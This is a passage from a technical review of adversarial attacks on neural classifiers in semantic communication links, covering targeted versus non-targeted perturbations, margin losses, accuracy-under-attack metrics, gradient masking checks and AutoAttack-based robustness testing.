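Their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Class A is the true class and currently wins.

For B to catch up with A, v − u has to reach 0.4. The shortest way there is along (−1, 1), which has norm √2, so the smallest L2 perturbation has norm 0.4/√2 = 0.283. It is δ = (−0.2, 0.2), and it brings A and B level at 1.8, with C still at 0.5. For C to catch up with A, −2u − v has to reach 1.5. The direction (−2, −1) has norm √5, so the smallest norm is 1.5/√5 = 0.671, with δ = (−0.6, −0.3). A and C are then level at 1.4, and B is just below them at 1.3. (The slightest further push breaks either tie.)

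The cheapest error is therefore B. Forcing C takes 2.4 times the norm, which is 5.6 times the power or 7.5 dB more.

An attacker who takes a single cross-entropy step does slightly worse. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.528, 0.354 and 0.118. The non-targeted gradient is

0.354 · (−1, 1) + 0.118 · (−2, −1) = (−0.590, 0.236)

Scaled to norm 1, this is (−0.928, 0.372). Each unit of length in this direction reduces the gap between A and B by 0.928 + 0.372 = 1.300, so the label changes at a length of 0.4/1.300 = 0.308. The step does not follow the shortest route to B because it is also pulled toward C.

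For target C, the step down the gradient is

0.528 · (−2, −1) + 0.354 · (−1, −2) = (−1.410, −1.236)

or (−0.752, −0.659) at norm 1. It closes the gap between A and C by 2 · 0.752 + 0.659 = 2.163 per unit of length, so C wins at 1.5/2.163 = 0.693. By then C is already well ahead of B.

The same calculation for target B gives a length of 0.295:

| Goal | Smallest L2 norm | One cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|
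| Any error | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| Target B | 0.283 | 0.295 |
| Target C | 0.671 | 0.693 |

An attacker who would accept any wrong label still does better here by targeting B than by using the non-targeted loss. Under an L∞ bound, the two approaches do equally well because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. FGSM needs ε = 0.2 to cause an error and ε = 0.5 to produce label C, which are the smallest possible values.

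### How the two goals are related

A perturbation that makes the receiver output t also makes it output something other than y. The smallest non-targeted perturbation is therefore the smallest of the targeted ones, so the best non-targeted attack never needs more power than the best targeted attack. This holds only for the true minimums, and a particular algorithm may well find a targeted perturbation smaller than its non-targeted one, as the cross-entropy steps above show.

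With two classes, targeted and non-targeted attacks have the same goal for any given sample, because there is only one wrong label. Their steps also point in the same direction, since each of the two sums has a single term with the same bracket, weighted by p(B) in the non-targeted case and by p(A) in the targeted case. Taking the sign of the gradient or normalising it removes the weight and makes the steps identical. If the attacker instead multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed strength, the steps differ in length. When the receiver is 90% certain of A, the targeted step is nine times as long as the non-targeted one.

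Accuracy under targeted and non-targeted attacks is directly comparable only when both figures cover the same inputs. *Task-Oriented Communications for NextG* (Sagduyu, Ulukus and Yener, 2022) reports attacks on a system that distinguishes BPSK from QPSK modulation. At a PNR of −5 dB, accuracy was 0.19 under the targeted attack and 0.27 under the non-targeted one, so the targeted attack seems to have done more damage despite having the harder goal. However, the targeted figure covers only BPSK signals pushed toward QPSK, which the paper reports were easier to flip, while the non-targeted figure averages over both types. If both types were equally common and the attack on BPSK was the same in both cases, accuracy on QPSK signals would have been about 0.35 under the non-targeted attack.

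### Attacking every wrong class in turn

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) leave out non-targeted attacks. They regard them as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show how a direct search can miss an error that exists. Their simplest case has a single input value and three classes, and only one of the two wrong classes can be reached, at the left end of the allowed interval. The direct search maximizes the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. This difference is V-shaped, so a run that starts in the right half climbs to the right end, where the classifier is still correct. Two runs from random starting points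 therefore find the error only 75% of the time. If each run instead targets a different wrong class and raises its score relative to the true class, the difference changes linearly with the input, and the run for the reachable class always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues repeated this with a million random linear classifiers, again with three classes and two runs. Where an error was possible, the direct search found it 96.16% of the time, falling to 92.39% where only one wrong class could be reached. They also proved that one run per wrong class always finds the best perturbation if the network is linear within the bound. The proof covers the usual norm bounds and any other convex set of allowed inputs.

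Real networks are only partly linear, and the measured gains from attacking each wrong class are small. On a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier by Mądry and colleagues, this method reduced accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for the direct search with the same number of gradient computations. On their MNIST classifier, the direct search was slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is far from linear around its data points, so extra random starts help more than a change of loss. For a semantic link, running both attacks is safest and takes little more computation.

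By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that their non-targeted attack on an 11-class modulation classifier did more damage than the best of ten targeted attacks at most of the power levels. They attribute this to its freer choice of direction, since the targeted attack can choose among only ten. However, the non-targeted attack also recomputed its gradient several times, while each targeted attack followed one straight line, so the difference may be due more to the number of steps than to the objective.

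Some of this radio work uses "targeted" loosely. In Sadeghi and Larsson's search, any change of label counts as success, even a change to a class the search was not stepping toward. The same is true of what Kim and colleagues call a targeted attack. By the definition used here, both attacks are non-targeted, though they use targeted directions. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* also computes a normalised step for each wrong class.

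### The Carlini–Wagner margin loss

Cross-entropy mixes all the classes. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks, and their preferred one looks only at the target and its strongest rival:

f(x + δ) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ s(i) − s(t), −κ )

As when this method is adapted to distortion, the attacker minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) with a safety margin κ, and searches for the smallest weight c that still produces the target label. The first term inside the outer maximum in f is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the target label t, so it is negative once t has the highest score.

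*From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), a study of sound classifiers, gives the non-targeted form alongside it:

f(x + δ) = max( s(y) − maxᵢ≠ᵧ s(i), −κ )

In the three-class example with κ = 0, the loss for target C starts at 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and has gradient (2, 1). A step of norm 0.671 down this gradient reaches C. The non-targeted loss starts at 0.4 with gradient (1, −1), and a step of norm 0.283 down that gradient reaches B. Both norms are the smallest possible because the third class does not affect the direction.

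With a margin of κ = 0.5, C has to lead by half a point, so the norm rises from 0.671 to 2.0/√5 = 0.894, which takes 2.5 dB more power. The extra power can be worthwhile on a radio link, since an attacker who stops exactly at the boundary will lose the target label in about half of all noise draws.

Carlini and Wagner compared the margin loss with cross-entropy on 1,000 MNIST digits with random targets. Both reached the target every time, but the average L2 norm was 3.47 with the margin loss and 4.35 with cross-entropy.

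### Very confident classifiers

Another weakness of the non-targeted cross-entropy gradient is that it shrinks toward zero as the classifier becomes certain of the right answer, because the weights in its sum add up to 1 − p(y). In exact arithmetic, normalising would restore its length, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, which leaves no gradient to normalise.

Suppose a designer multiplies all three scores in the example by 1,000. The classifier makes the same decision for every input, and a perturbation of norm 0.283 still causes an error. But the probability of B is now e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which rounds to zero in the single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD stays at its starting point. Judged by this attack alone, the classifier would appear very robust.

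Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD had little effect. The attack worked once they divided the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any decision.

Cross-entropy on a target label does not have this problem at the start. If p(A) is close to 1, the targeted sum reduces to ∇s(t) − ∇s(A), which is not scaled down. Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor performance of cross-entropy to tiny gradients near the original image, but that explanation does not fit a loss of −log p(t). It does fit another of their seven objectives, which uses the probability p(t) directly and succeeded on only 55% of random targets in one version of the attack. A likelier reason for the larger cross-entropy perturbations is that the loss also depends on the other classes and keeps falling as p(t) rises, even after the target is already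 the top class.

The margin loss avoids the rounding problem because it uses the scores before softmax, but its size still depends on the scale of those scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, this gives −0.4/1.5 = −0.27 at any scale. Across 43 image classifiers under an L∞ bound, the best version of ordinary PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with the scaled loss. Cross-entropy alone therefore overstated the models' average accuracy under attack by more than four percentage points. Under an L2 bound, the usual one for radio signals, the choice of loss made little difference.

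### Choosing the target

In a real attack the target usually follows from what the attacker wants, such as the label "no intruder" at a monitoring centre. In a test, researchers have to choose, and the common choices are:

- **Fixed:** the same wrong class for every sample, leaving out samples that already belong to it.
- **Random:** a wrong class drawn afresh for each sample.
- **Least likely:** the class with the lowest probability on the clean input.
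- **Easiest or hardest:** the class that needs the smallest or largest perturbation, which the tester finds by attacking all of them.

The choice of target can matter more than the choice of algorithm. With the margin loss, Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with an average L2 norm of 1.94 on MNIST for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. On these averages, the hardest target takes almost ten times the power of the easiest. A report that a system resists targeted attacks therefore means little unless it states how the targets were chosen. The perturbation needed for the easiest target also measures non-targeted robustness, since a non-targeted attack succeeds with any error.

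The least likely class is often a hard target but not always the hardest, because distance depends on the score gap divided by the norm of the difference between the gradients, not just on the gap. If B's gradient in the example were (0.9, 0), its score would change almost as A's does. The distance to B would then be 0.4/0.1 = 4.0, and C would be a much easier target despite its lower score.

Attacking every class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 targets per image. Gowal and colleagues targeted only the highest-scoring wrong classes, and on three of their four CIFAR-10 models, targeting the top two was enough to clearly beat the direct search.

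### Attacking only some source classes

Sagduyu and colleagues define the targeted attack more narrowly. The attacker picks a set of source classes as well as a target, and perturbs only samples from the source classes:

minimise L(x + δ, t) if y is in the source set; otherwise δ = 0

For the security camera, the source class would be "intruder" and the target class "no intruder". With only these two labels, the attack on each intruder picture is the same as a non-targeted one. Limiting the attack to intruder pictures still matters, because a non-targeted attack on every picture would also set off false alarms and alert the staff.

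A restricted attacker also transmits less often. If one picture in a hundred shows an intruder, attacking only those pictures reduces the average power by 20 dB compared with attacking every picture at the same strength. However, the attacker has to know which pictures show an intruder. This is easy for an intruder who carries a deceptive object, but much harder for someone with a transmitter outside.

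An attacker who cannot tell the messages apart would need a single perturbation δ that moves the source classes to t without changing how the others are classified. The objective then needs a second term that keeps the loss low on the true labels of all other samples. This is harder because the same δ must satisfy both terms.

### Rebuilt pictures and sentences

Both objectives carry over to links that end in a picture instead of a label. The squared error takes the place of cross-entropy:

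- **Non-targeted:** maximise ‖x̂(δ) − x‖²
- **Targeted:** minimise ‖x̂(δ) − x̂ₜ‖²

Here x̂(δ) is the image reconstructed under attack and x̂ₜ is the image the attacker wants the receiver to see. The sign changes for the same reason as before. The distortion attack of Zhang and colleagues uses the non-targeted form.

*Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (2021) applies both forms to learned image compression, which has an encoder and a decoder but no radio channel. Its targeted attack also penalises the size of the perturbation. It uses the reconstruction of the chosen picture as x̂ₜ, a sensible target because the decoder can certainly produce it. The attack worked on models trained for low pixel error and on models trained for MS-SSIM, a measure of perceived similarity. The attacker can also use a mask to steer only one region of the picture.

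The targeted attack is easier to start because the output is initially far from the target picture and the gradient is normally large. The non-targeted attack starts with a small gradient if the link works well.

A targeted objective is harder to reach than a non-targeted one. For example, a decoder might multiply a change in one radio symbol by 2 and a change in another by 0.5, with the results affecting separate parts of the picture. An attacker can cause an output error of norm 1 somewhere in the picture by changing the first symbol by 0.5. Causing an error of the same size in the part controlled by the second symbol requires a change of 2, which takes 16 times the power. Many other changes are impossible to produce. For small perturbations, a decoder that turns 40 symbols into 784 pixels can change the picture in at most 40 independent directions.

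An attack on a reconstructed picture, unlike one on a label, has no natural boundary between success and failure, so the attacker or tester has to set a threshold. A large pixel error may also leave the meaning unchanged, as when a digit becomes uniformly brighter but keeps its label. Fallahreyhani and colleagues therefore distinguish radio attacks that raise the reconstruction loss from those that raise the semantic task loss.

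For text, a typical receiver chooses each word by softmax over a vocabulary, so each position in the sentence is a separate classification. A non-targeted attacker raises the summed cross-entropy loss for the true words, while a targeted attacker lowers it for the words of a chosen sentence. If the receiver predicts each word from the ones before it, the targeted attacker computes the loss for each word using the chosen sentence's earlier words as context.

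A whole sentence is a difficult target because every word has to be right. If each of ten target words has a probability of 0.9 given the words before it, the full sentence has a probability of only 0.35. An attacker may do better by changing one decisive word, such as "stop" to "go", and adding a loss term that keeps the other words unchanged. In the non-targeted case, the loss can overstate the damage. For example, a receiver that outputs "car" for "automobile" has a high loss at that position but preserves the meaning. A fair test has to compare the meanings of the sent and decoded sentences, which again requires a way to measure meaning.

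These calculations suit channel-domain attacks because radio symbols can change by any small amount, even when they carry text. In the source domain, there is no small step from one word to the next, so the attacker has to search through substitutions and can use the gradient at most to choose which words to try.

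## Accuracy under attack as a measure of attack strength

Accuracy under attack is the share of test samples that the task classifier still labels correctly when an attacker perturbs each of them within the norm bound. The lower it is, the stronger the attack. Besides the norm and ε, a report has to state the SNR and the attacker's knowledge. For a white-box attacker who knows the message but cannot foresee the channel noise, the lowest possible accuracy is

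A(ε) = mean over (x, y) of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of P(output = y) ]

where P is the probability over the channel noise at the stated SNR.

The attacker's knowledge determines where the minimum goes. An attacker who also sees the noise, as Zhang and colleagues assume, can choose a new δ for every noise draw, so the minimum moves inside the average over the noise. An attacker with an input-agnostic perturbation has to use the same δ for every message, so the minimum moves outside both averages. Moving the minimum outward never lowers the accuracy. Suppose the noise takes one of two equally likely forms, and for a given picture, one perturbation causes an error only under the first form, another only under the second, and none works under both. The accuracy is then 0 if the attacker sees the noise and can always pick the right perturbation, and 0.5 if the attacker doesn't see it and succeeds half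 the time.

### Every attack gives an upper bound

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) notes that this minimum is intractable to compute for most networks. Testers therefore run an attack that finds some δ for each sample, and the accuracy at that δ is an upper bound on the minimum, or worst-case, accuracy. A better attack can lower this bound, but no attack can raise it, because a sample misclassified under one attack still counts as an error.

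A weak attack makes a system look robust. If one link has an accuracy of 0.6 under FGSM and another has 0.4 under a long PGD run, the first link may still be more fragile.

Testers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a sample as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier and measured accuracies between 29.1% and 69.6%. The classifier was correct under all four attacks on only 26.9% of the samples.

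On a noisy link, counting a picture as broken if any of several perturbations causes an error can exaggerate the damage. Suppose channel noise alone causes an error on a picture 10% of the time, and a tester tries 20 useless perturbations with one noise draw each. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, so the picture would usually count as broken even though the perturbations had no effect. Measuring accuracy on new noise draws after choosing the perturbation avoids this.

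### Accuracy, error rate and attack success rate

Attack success rate sounds like the opposite of accuracy under attack, but papers define it in different ways. Take an invented test with 10,000 samples, of which the classifier gets 9,300 right before the attack and 1,100 after it. Assume that the attack does not correct any of the original errors. Then:

- Accuracy under attack is 1,100/10,000 = 0.11.
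- The error rate is 8,900/10,000 = 0.89.
- The success rate among samples first classified correctly is 8,200/9,300 = 0.88.

The error rate counts the 700 ordinary errors as successes for the attacker. Sagduyu and colleagues define attack success rate this way for non-targeted attacks, as the average error probability of the task classifier. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count a success only if the label was correct before the attack, while others count any change of label. Under the second rule, an attack could count as successful for correcting a classifier's mistake.

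The difference is small here because the attack is strong and the clean accuracy is high. At low SNR, the difference can dominate the result. If a link's accuracy is 0.70 without an attack, a perturbation of zero has a "success rate" of 0.30 by the first convention.

Channel noise also complicates the second convention, because a picture that arrives correctly once may fail the next time. Suppose every picture has a 7% chance of an error, independently on each transmission. If the tester selects the pictures that arrive correctly and sends them again without an attack, 7% will fail. The tester should therefore report the error rate from this second transmission, or use the same noise draws with and without the attack.

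Each of these shares also has a sampling error. For a share p measured on n samples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.11 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.003 and the 95% interval is about 0.104 to 0.116. Smaller tests are common because strong attacks are slow. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 samples per model, which gives a margin of about ±3 percentage points if the accuracy is near 50%.

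Running two attacks on the same samples allows a more precise comparison. Suppose the second attack succeeds on every sample the first did and on 100 more, so accuracy falls from 0.11 to 0.10. The confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap, but the standard error of the 0.01 difference is only 0.001. These intervals do not include the error from using a weak attack, which can be far larger.

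### Averaging over targets

For targeted attacks, the average depends on how the tester combines the classes. Suppose a link with three classes has these success rates:

| True class | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |

The mean of the six rates is 0.33. The average is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.47 if the attacker picks the best target for each true class, and (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.20 if the attacker picks the worst. A paper could truthfully report any of these as the success rate of the targeted attack.

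Sagduyu and colleagues plot two averages of the targeted attack's success rate, one using the best target for each true class and the other using the best true class for each target. Both choices favour the attacker, and in the example both averages happen to equal 0.47. The non-targeted attack still had a higher success rate than the plotted averages, so its lead over a plain average of all pairs would have been larger.

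An attacker who picks the best target for each sample can do better still. The table does not show how many samples in each class can be misclassified as either of the other two, so it only gives a range for this attacker's success rate. The range is 60% to 70% for class A and 47% to 67% for the average over all three classes.

Accuracy under a targeted attack also isn't 1 minus the success rate, because a failed attempt may produce a different wrong label. Both figures are useful in a security test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker proves more by reaching random targets, while a defender proves more by withstanding non-targeted attacks. They add that a non-targeted error on ImageNet may not mean much, since it can be a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. How much an error changes the meaning matters a good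 deal for a link that is supposed to preserve it.

### Curves and smallest perturbations

Accuracy measured at a single value of ε can be misleading. One CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein tested had an accuracy of 92.8% without an attack, 42.6% at an L∞ bound of ε = 4/255 and 6.4% at ε = 8/255. Testing it at only one bound would have made it look either fairly robust or almost defenceless, depending on the bound.

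A curve of accuracy against the perturbation budget ε starts at the clean accuracy and should never rise, because every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. For radio attacks, the horizontal axis is usually the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) or perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) in decibels. These scales have no point for zero power, so a plot needs a separate line for the unattacked accuracy. If the curves of two systems cross, neither system is more robust at every budget.

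The alternative is to measure the smallest perturbation that breaks each sample. Suppose five samples need perturbations with norms of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 means that the classifier is already wrong. Accuracy at any ε is the share of samples that need more than ε, so it is 0.8 at ε = 0.1 and 0.4 at ε = 0.4. One search per sample therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε. The area under this curve equals the mean smallest norm, here 0.38. The median is 0.3 and depends less on a few very robust samples. In practice, a search finds only upper bounds on these norms.

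If the receiver's output is a picture, the tester has to replace "wrong label" with a set amount of damage. Zhang and colleagues define robustness as

ρ* = min ρ such that D ≥ D*

where ρ is the attacker's average power, D the average distortion and D* the target. The difference between two systems comes out directly in decibels. However, the tester has to choose D*, and an average can hide how the damage is spread. If the distortion is 0.01 without an attack, the attacker can reach an average of 0.03 by raising every picture to 0.03, or by raising one picture in ten to 0.21 and leaving the rest alone. The second attack might destroy the meaning of a tenth of the pictures, and the first might change no labels at all.

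### Why accuracy can fall below chance

With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10. Jamming that wipes out the signal reduces a receiver's accuracy to about that level, because the output no longer depends on the input. An attacker who knows the true label can reduce accuracy further, even to zero, by steering each sample away from that label.

Accuracy below chance shows that the output still carries information about the message. With two classes, swapping the output labels of a receiver with an accuracy of 0 would make it perfectly accurate. The attack has made the classifier choose the wrong label without removing the information from the signal.

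Some levels of robustness are impossible. Carlini and colleagues explain that under an L∞ bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar digit of another class is below 9. A paper that reports a larger median for its smallest successful perturbations must contain a mistake, since the attacker could have substituted the other digit.

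### Checks for a misleading result

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons, and Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks:

- **Many steps should beat one.** PGD should leave a lower accuracy than FGSM at the same ε. If it doesn't, the iterations are probably stuck.
- **White-box should beat black-box.** An attacker with the gradients can do everything an attacker without them can.
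- **A larger ε should do more damage, and a very large one should bring accuracy to zero.** At that point, the attacker can replace the message with a different one.
- **Random noise should do worse.** If 100,000 random perturbations of a sample turn up an error that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs work.
- **Twice as many steps should change nothing.** If accuracy is still falling, the attack has not converged.

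*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a large gap between single-step and multi-step attacks as a further sign, because such a gap suggests that the gradient at the starting point is not a useful guide. This is weaker evidence than the other signs, since several short steps can beat one long step even on a network with good gradients.

Croce and Hein tested a defended CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 93.5%. A gradient attack with cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 89.5%. A black-box attack reduced it to 35.8%, which should have been impossible if the gradient attack were working. With a targeted loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores, the gradient attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

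A system can fail this check without being fragile. On the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the black-box attack also did better than the gradient attacks, reducing accuracy to 88.6% compared with 90.6%. The gradient attacks had missed some errors, but the classifier was still hard to attack.

The third check needs some adjustment on a radio link. An attacker who replaces the message still cannot control the noise, which will occasionally restore the right label by chance. Accuracy should therefore approach zero but may not reach it. A channel-domain attacker who does not know the transmitted signal cannot cancel it exactly, but with unlimited power can drown it out with another message.

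Sagduyu and colleagues ran the random-noise check, the familiar comparison with Gaussian jamming, at an SNR of 5 dB. Their calculated perturbation greatly reduced accuracy even at low PNR, while Gaussian noise had little effect until its power was far above that of the receiver noise. This shows that their gradients were useful, but not that their single-step attack came close to the worst case.

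### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Most failed checks are due to gradient masking, where a network has errors but its gradients are useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause this by design, and all three can occur in a semantic link.

Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative. Suppose a receiver rounds each received value to +1 or −1 before decoding. Values of 0.20 and 0.19 both become 1, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues get around this by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The simplest approximation is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If the decoder's gradient then points toward a lower value, the attacker keeps lowering the input until it falls below zero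 and the rounded value flips to −1.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness, including channel noise, and the attacker can handle them by averaging over noise draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as a receiver that cleans up a signal by passing it through a network many times. The attacker can sometimes avoid them by rewriting the problem in terms of variables whose gradients do neither.

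Athalye and colleagues reviewed nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially, staying within each defence's stated limits on the attacker.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of a particular defence. There is no standard procedure for designing one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines thirteen defences by looking for reasons each might fail, building a loss function that exploits the suspected weakness, and revising it after every attempt. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, since standard attacks were tuned on older defences. Adaptive testing remains a gap for semantic links. Fallahreyhani and colleagues test their defended receiver against four kinds of source-domain attack but leave attacks on its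 individual parts to future work, so its true accuracy under attack could be well below what they measured.

### AutoAttack and the present state of testing

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and a tester who wants a system to look good has little reason to try hard. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack:

- PGD with an automatic step size and the non-targeted cross-entropy loss.
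- The same method with a targeted, scaled margin loss, run against nine wrong classes.
- A targeted search for the smallest perturbation, also run against nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries.

The automatic step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far. A sample counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

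Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers with deterministic defences. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case, the original paper had used PGD with 180 restarts, and the results differed by only 0.03 points. These results are strong evidence that researchers used to test their own defences poorly, but weaker evidence that AutoAttack finds the true minimum accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimal test.

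A test of a semantic link should start from the version of the package that Croce and Hein adapted for classifiers with built-in randomness, because the standard version does not suit a noisy link. They averaged each gradient over 20 draws and made Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out the smallest-perturbation search because it stops at the decision boundary, where a little randomness can undo the error. Accuracy again came out lower than reported in all nine cases, and this time the strongest single attack used the plain cross-entropy loss.

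AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, calls the status of robustness evaluation "contested and evolving". It reports that even TRADES, a well-established training method, masks gradients under some settings. It also reports that tests of defences that clean their inputs with diffusion models often overstate robustness because they use faulty gradients or a single random run. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute problems in evaluation to mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attack implementations under the same conditions.

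Researchers have also looked for signs of robustness that take less computation to measure. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small clothing-image classifiers. Average loss curves and the stability of the gradient's direction were similar across hardened models whose accuracy under attack differed substantially. The number of steps until the first error distinguished the models better. Durgule concludes that such diagnostics can supplement accuracy under attack but not replace it.

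AI agents may make adaptive attacks easier to write. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language models the papers and code of published defences and asked them to write attacks. Their best combination of agents broke 87% of simplified, exercise-style defences and 37% of those with original research code. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. Getting the code to run was also an obstacle. For the paper's March 2025 version, the team could reproduce only 46 of the 211 papers they had selected with public code.

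Little of this testing has been done on communication systems. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that public rankings of image classifiers excluded defences with randomness or non-differentiable parts because they were hard to evaluate. The same rule would have excluded a link with a random channel.

### SNR and reconstruction error

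On a communication link, accuracy depends on both the SNR and ε, so a full result must report accuracy across values of both, along with the accuracy without an attack. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 0.60 to 0.40 at 0 dB and from 0.95 to 0.55 at 20 dB. Accuracy under attack is higher at 20 dB, but the drop caused by the attack is twice as large.

For channel-domain attacks, the result also depends on which power ratio stays fixed as the SNR changes. Fallahreyhani and colleagues plot results from −5 to 20 dB SNR with the attacker transmitting 10 dB below the sender. If both signals lose the same power on the way, the PNR rises from −15 to +10 dB across that range. If the PNR were fixed instead, the attacker would become weaker relative to the signal as the SNR improved, so the same link could look much more robust at high SNR.

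Under fading, accuracy is also averaged over channel gains that change from one transmission to the next. An accuracy of 0.5 may then mean that every picture has an even chance of being classified correctly, or that half the transmissions are almost always classified correctly and the other half almost never. The difference matters to an attacker who can wait for a favourable gain, so a test should also report how accuracy varies with the gain.

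Finally, accuracy can collapse while the reconstructed image stays close to the original. Sagduyu and colleagues report that a non-targeted source-domain attack of strength 0.3 reduced accuracy to 0.11 with an MSE of 0.09, which they describe as small. That description is generous, because a receiver that always output a black square would have an MSE of only about 0.11, given that MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. They also observe, more convincingly, that targeted and non-targeted attacks caused almost the same reconstruction error but had different success rates, so pixel error does not determine label error.

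A better test would be to add random noise to the reconstructed images until the MSE matches that of the attack, then measure accuracy again. If most of the noisy digits were still classified correctly, the loss of meaning under attack would be due to the direction of the perturbation, not the amount of distortion.

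## Simulations with full knowledge of the system

Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from white-box simulations. Sagduyu and colleagues gave an early demonstration on MNIST, in a study that appeared online in 2022 and in *IEEE Communications Magazine* in 2023. They trained the networks on 60,000 digits and tested them on 10,000 others. In every attack, the encoder sent 40 symbols per digit over a channel that only added noise, at an SNR of 5 dB, and the attacker took a single FGSM step.

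### Perturbed digits

Adding a non-targeted perturbation of strength 0.3 to the picture before encoding reduced accuracy to 0.11. Targeted attacks also succeeded often, but on average less often than non-targeted ones, partly because the link's ordinary errors all count as non-targeted successes.

An accuracy of 0.11 is close to guessing, and it can arise in several ways. The classifier may be giving scattered wrong answers. It may also be giving the same answer for every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits are ones and a classifier that always outputs "1" would score 0.11. Or the attack may push most digits to a particular wrong label and fail on the remaining 11%. Counting the output labels for each true digit would distinguish these cases.

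A better attack would probably have left less than 0.11. A step of 0.3 covers almost a third of the range from black to white, and the gradient at the original picture is unreliable that far away. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Communications via Multi-Task Learning and Adversarial Perturbations* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, supports this. It uses the attack as a defence, with a friendly transmitter adding perturbations to confuse an eavesdropper's classifier. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PGD confused the classifier more than FGSM did with the same budget. Extra steps helped further, though their benefit levelled off quickly when the encoder sent few symbols. The friendly transmitter also had to avoid disrupting the intended receiver, a constraint an attacker would not have.

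### Did the pictures survive?

The attack in the digit study raises the MSE almost fivefold, from 0.019 to 0.09, which lowers the PSNR from 17.2 to 10.5 dB. This is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that the attack changes the meaning while leaving the picture nearly intact. The damage target that Zhang and colleagues set for colour pictures, 15 dB, is less severe.

The average of all MNIST digits, a grey blur, is a stricter baseline than the black square considered earlier. The variance of each pixel across the dataset averages about 0.067, so a receiver that ignored the radio signal and always displayed this blur would have an MSE of about 0.067, lower than the 0.09 under attack. The MSE between two randomly chosen digits is about 0.134, so an MSE of 0.09 is large enough for many of the images to have turned into different digits.

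The source of the error is less clear. Changing every pixel by 0.3 without clipping also gives a mean squared error of 0.09, so a link that reproduced the altered picture perfectly would have the same error. But the decoder receives only 40 symbols and has learned to draw only digits, so it cannot reproduce an arbitrary pattern of 784 changes. It more likely draws a distorted digit or a different one. If the attacker scaled the plain gradient instead of its sign, the input probably changed less, and the link itself produced most of the error. The numbers alone don't support the claim that reconstruction stays good. Showing the rebuilt pictures to people would settle whether the attack fools only the classifier.

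### Calculated perturbations against jamming

In the channel domain, the digit attack needed far less power than Gaussian jamming. The group's companion study of task-oriented communication, also from 2022, quantifies a similar comparison.

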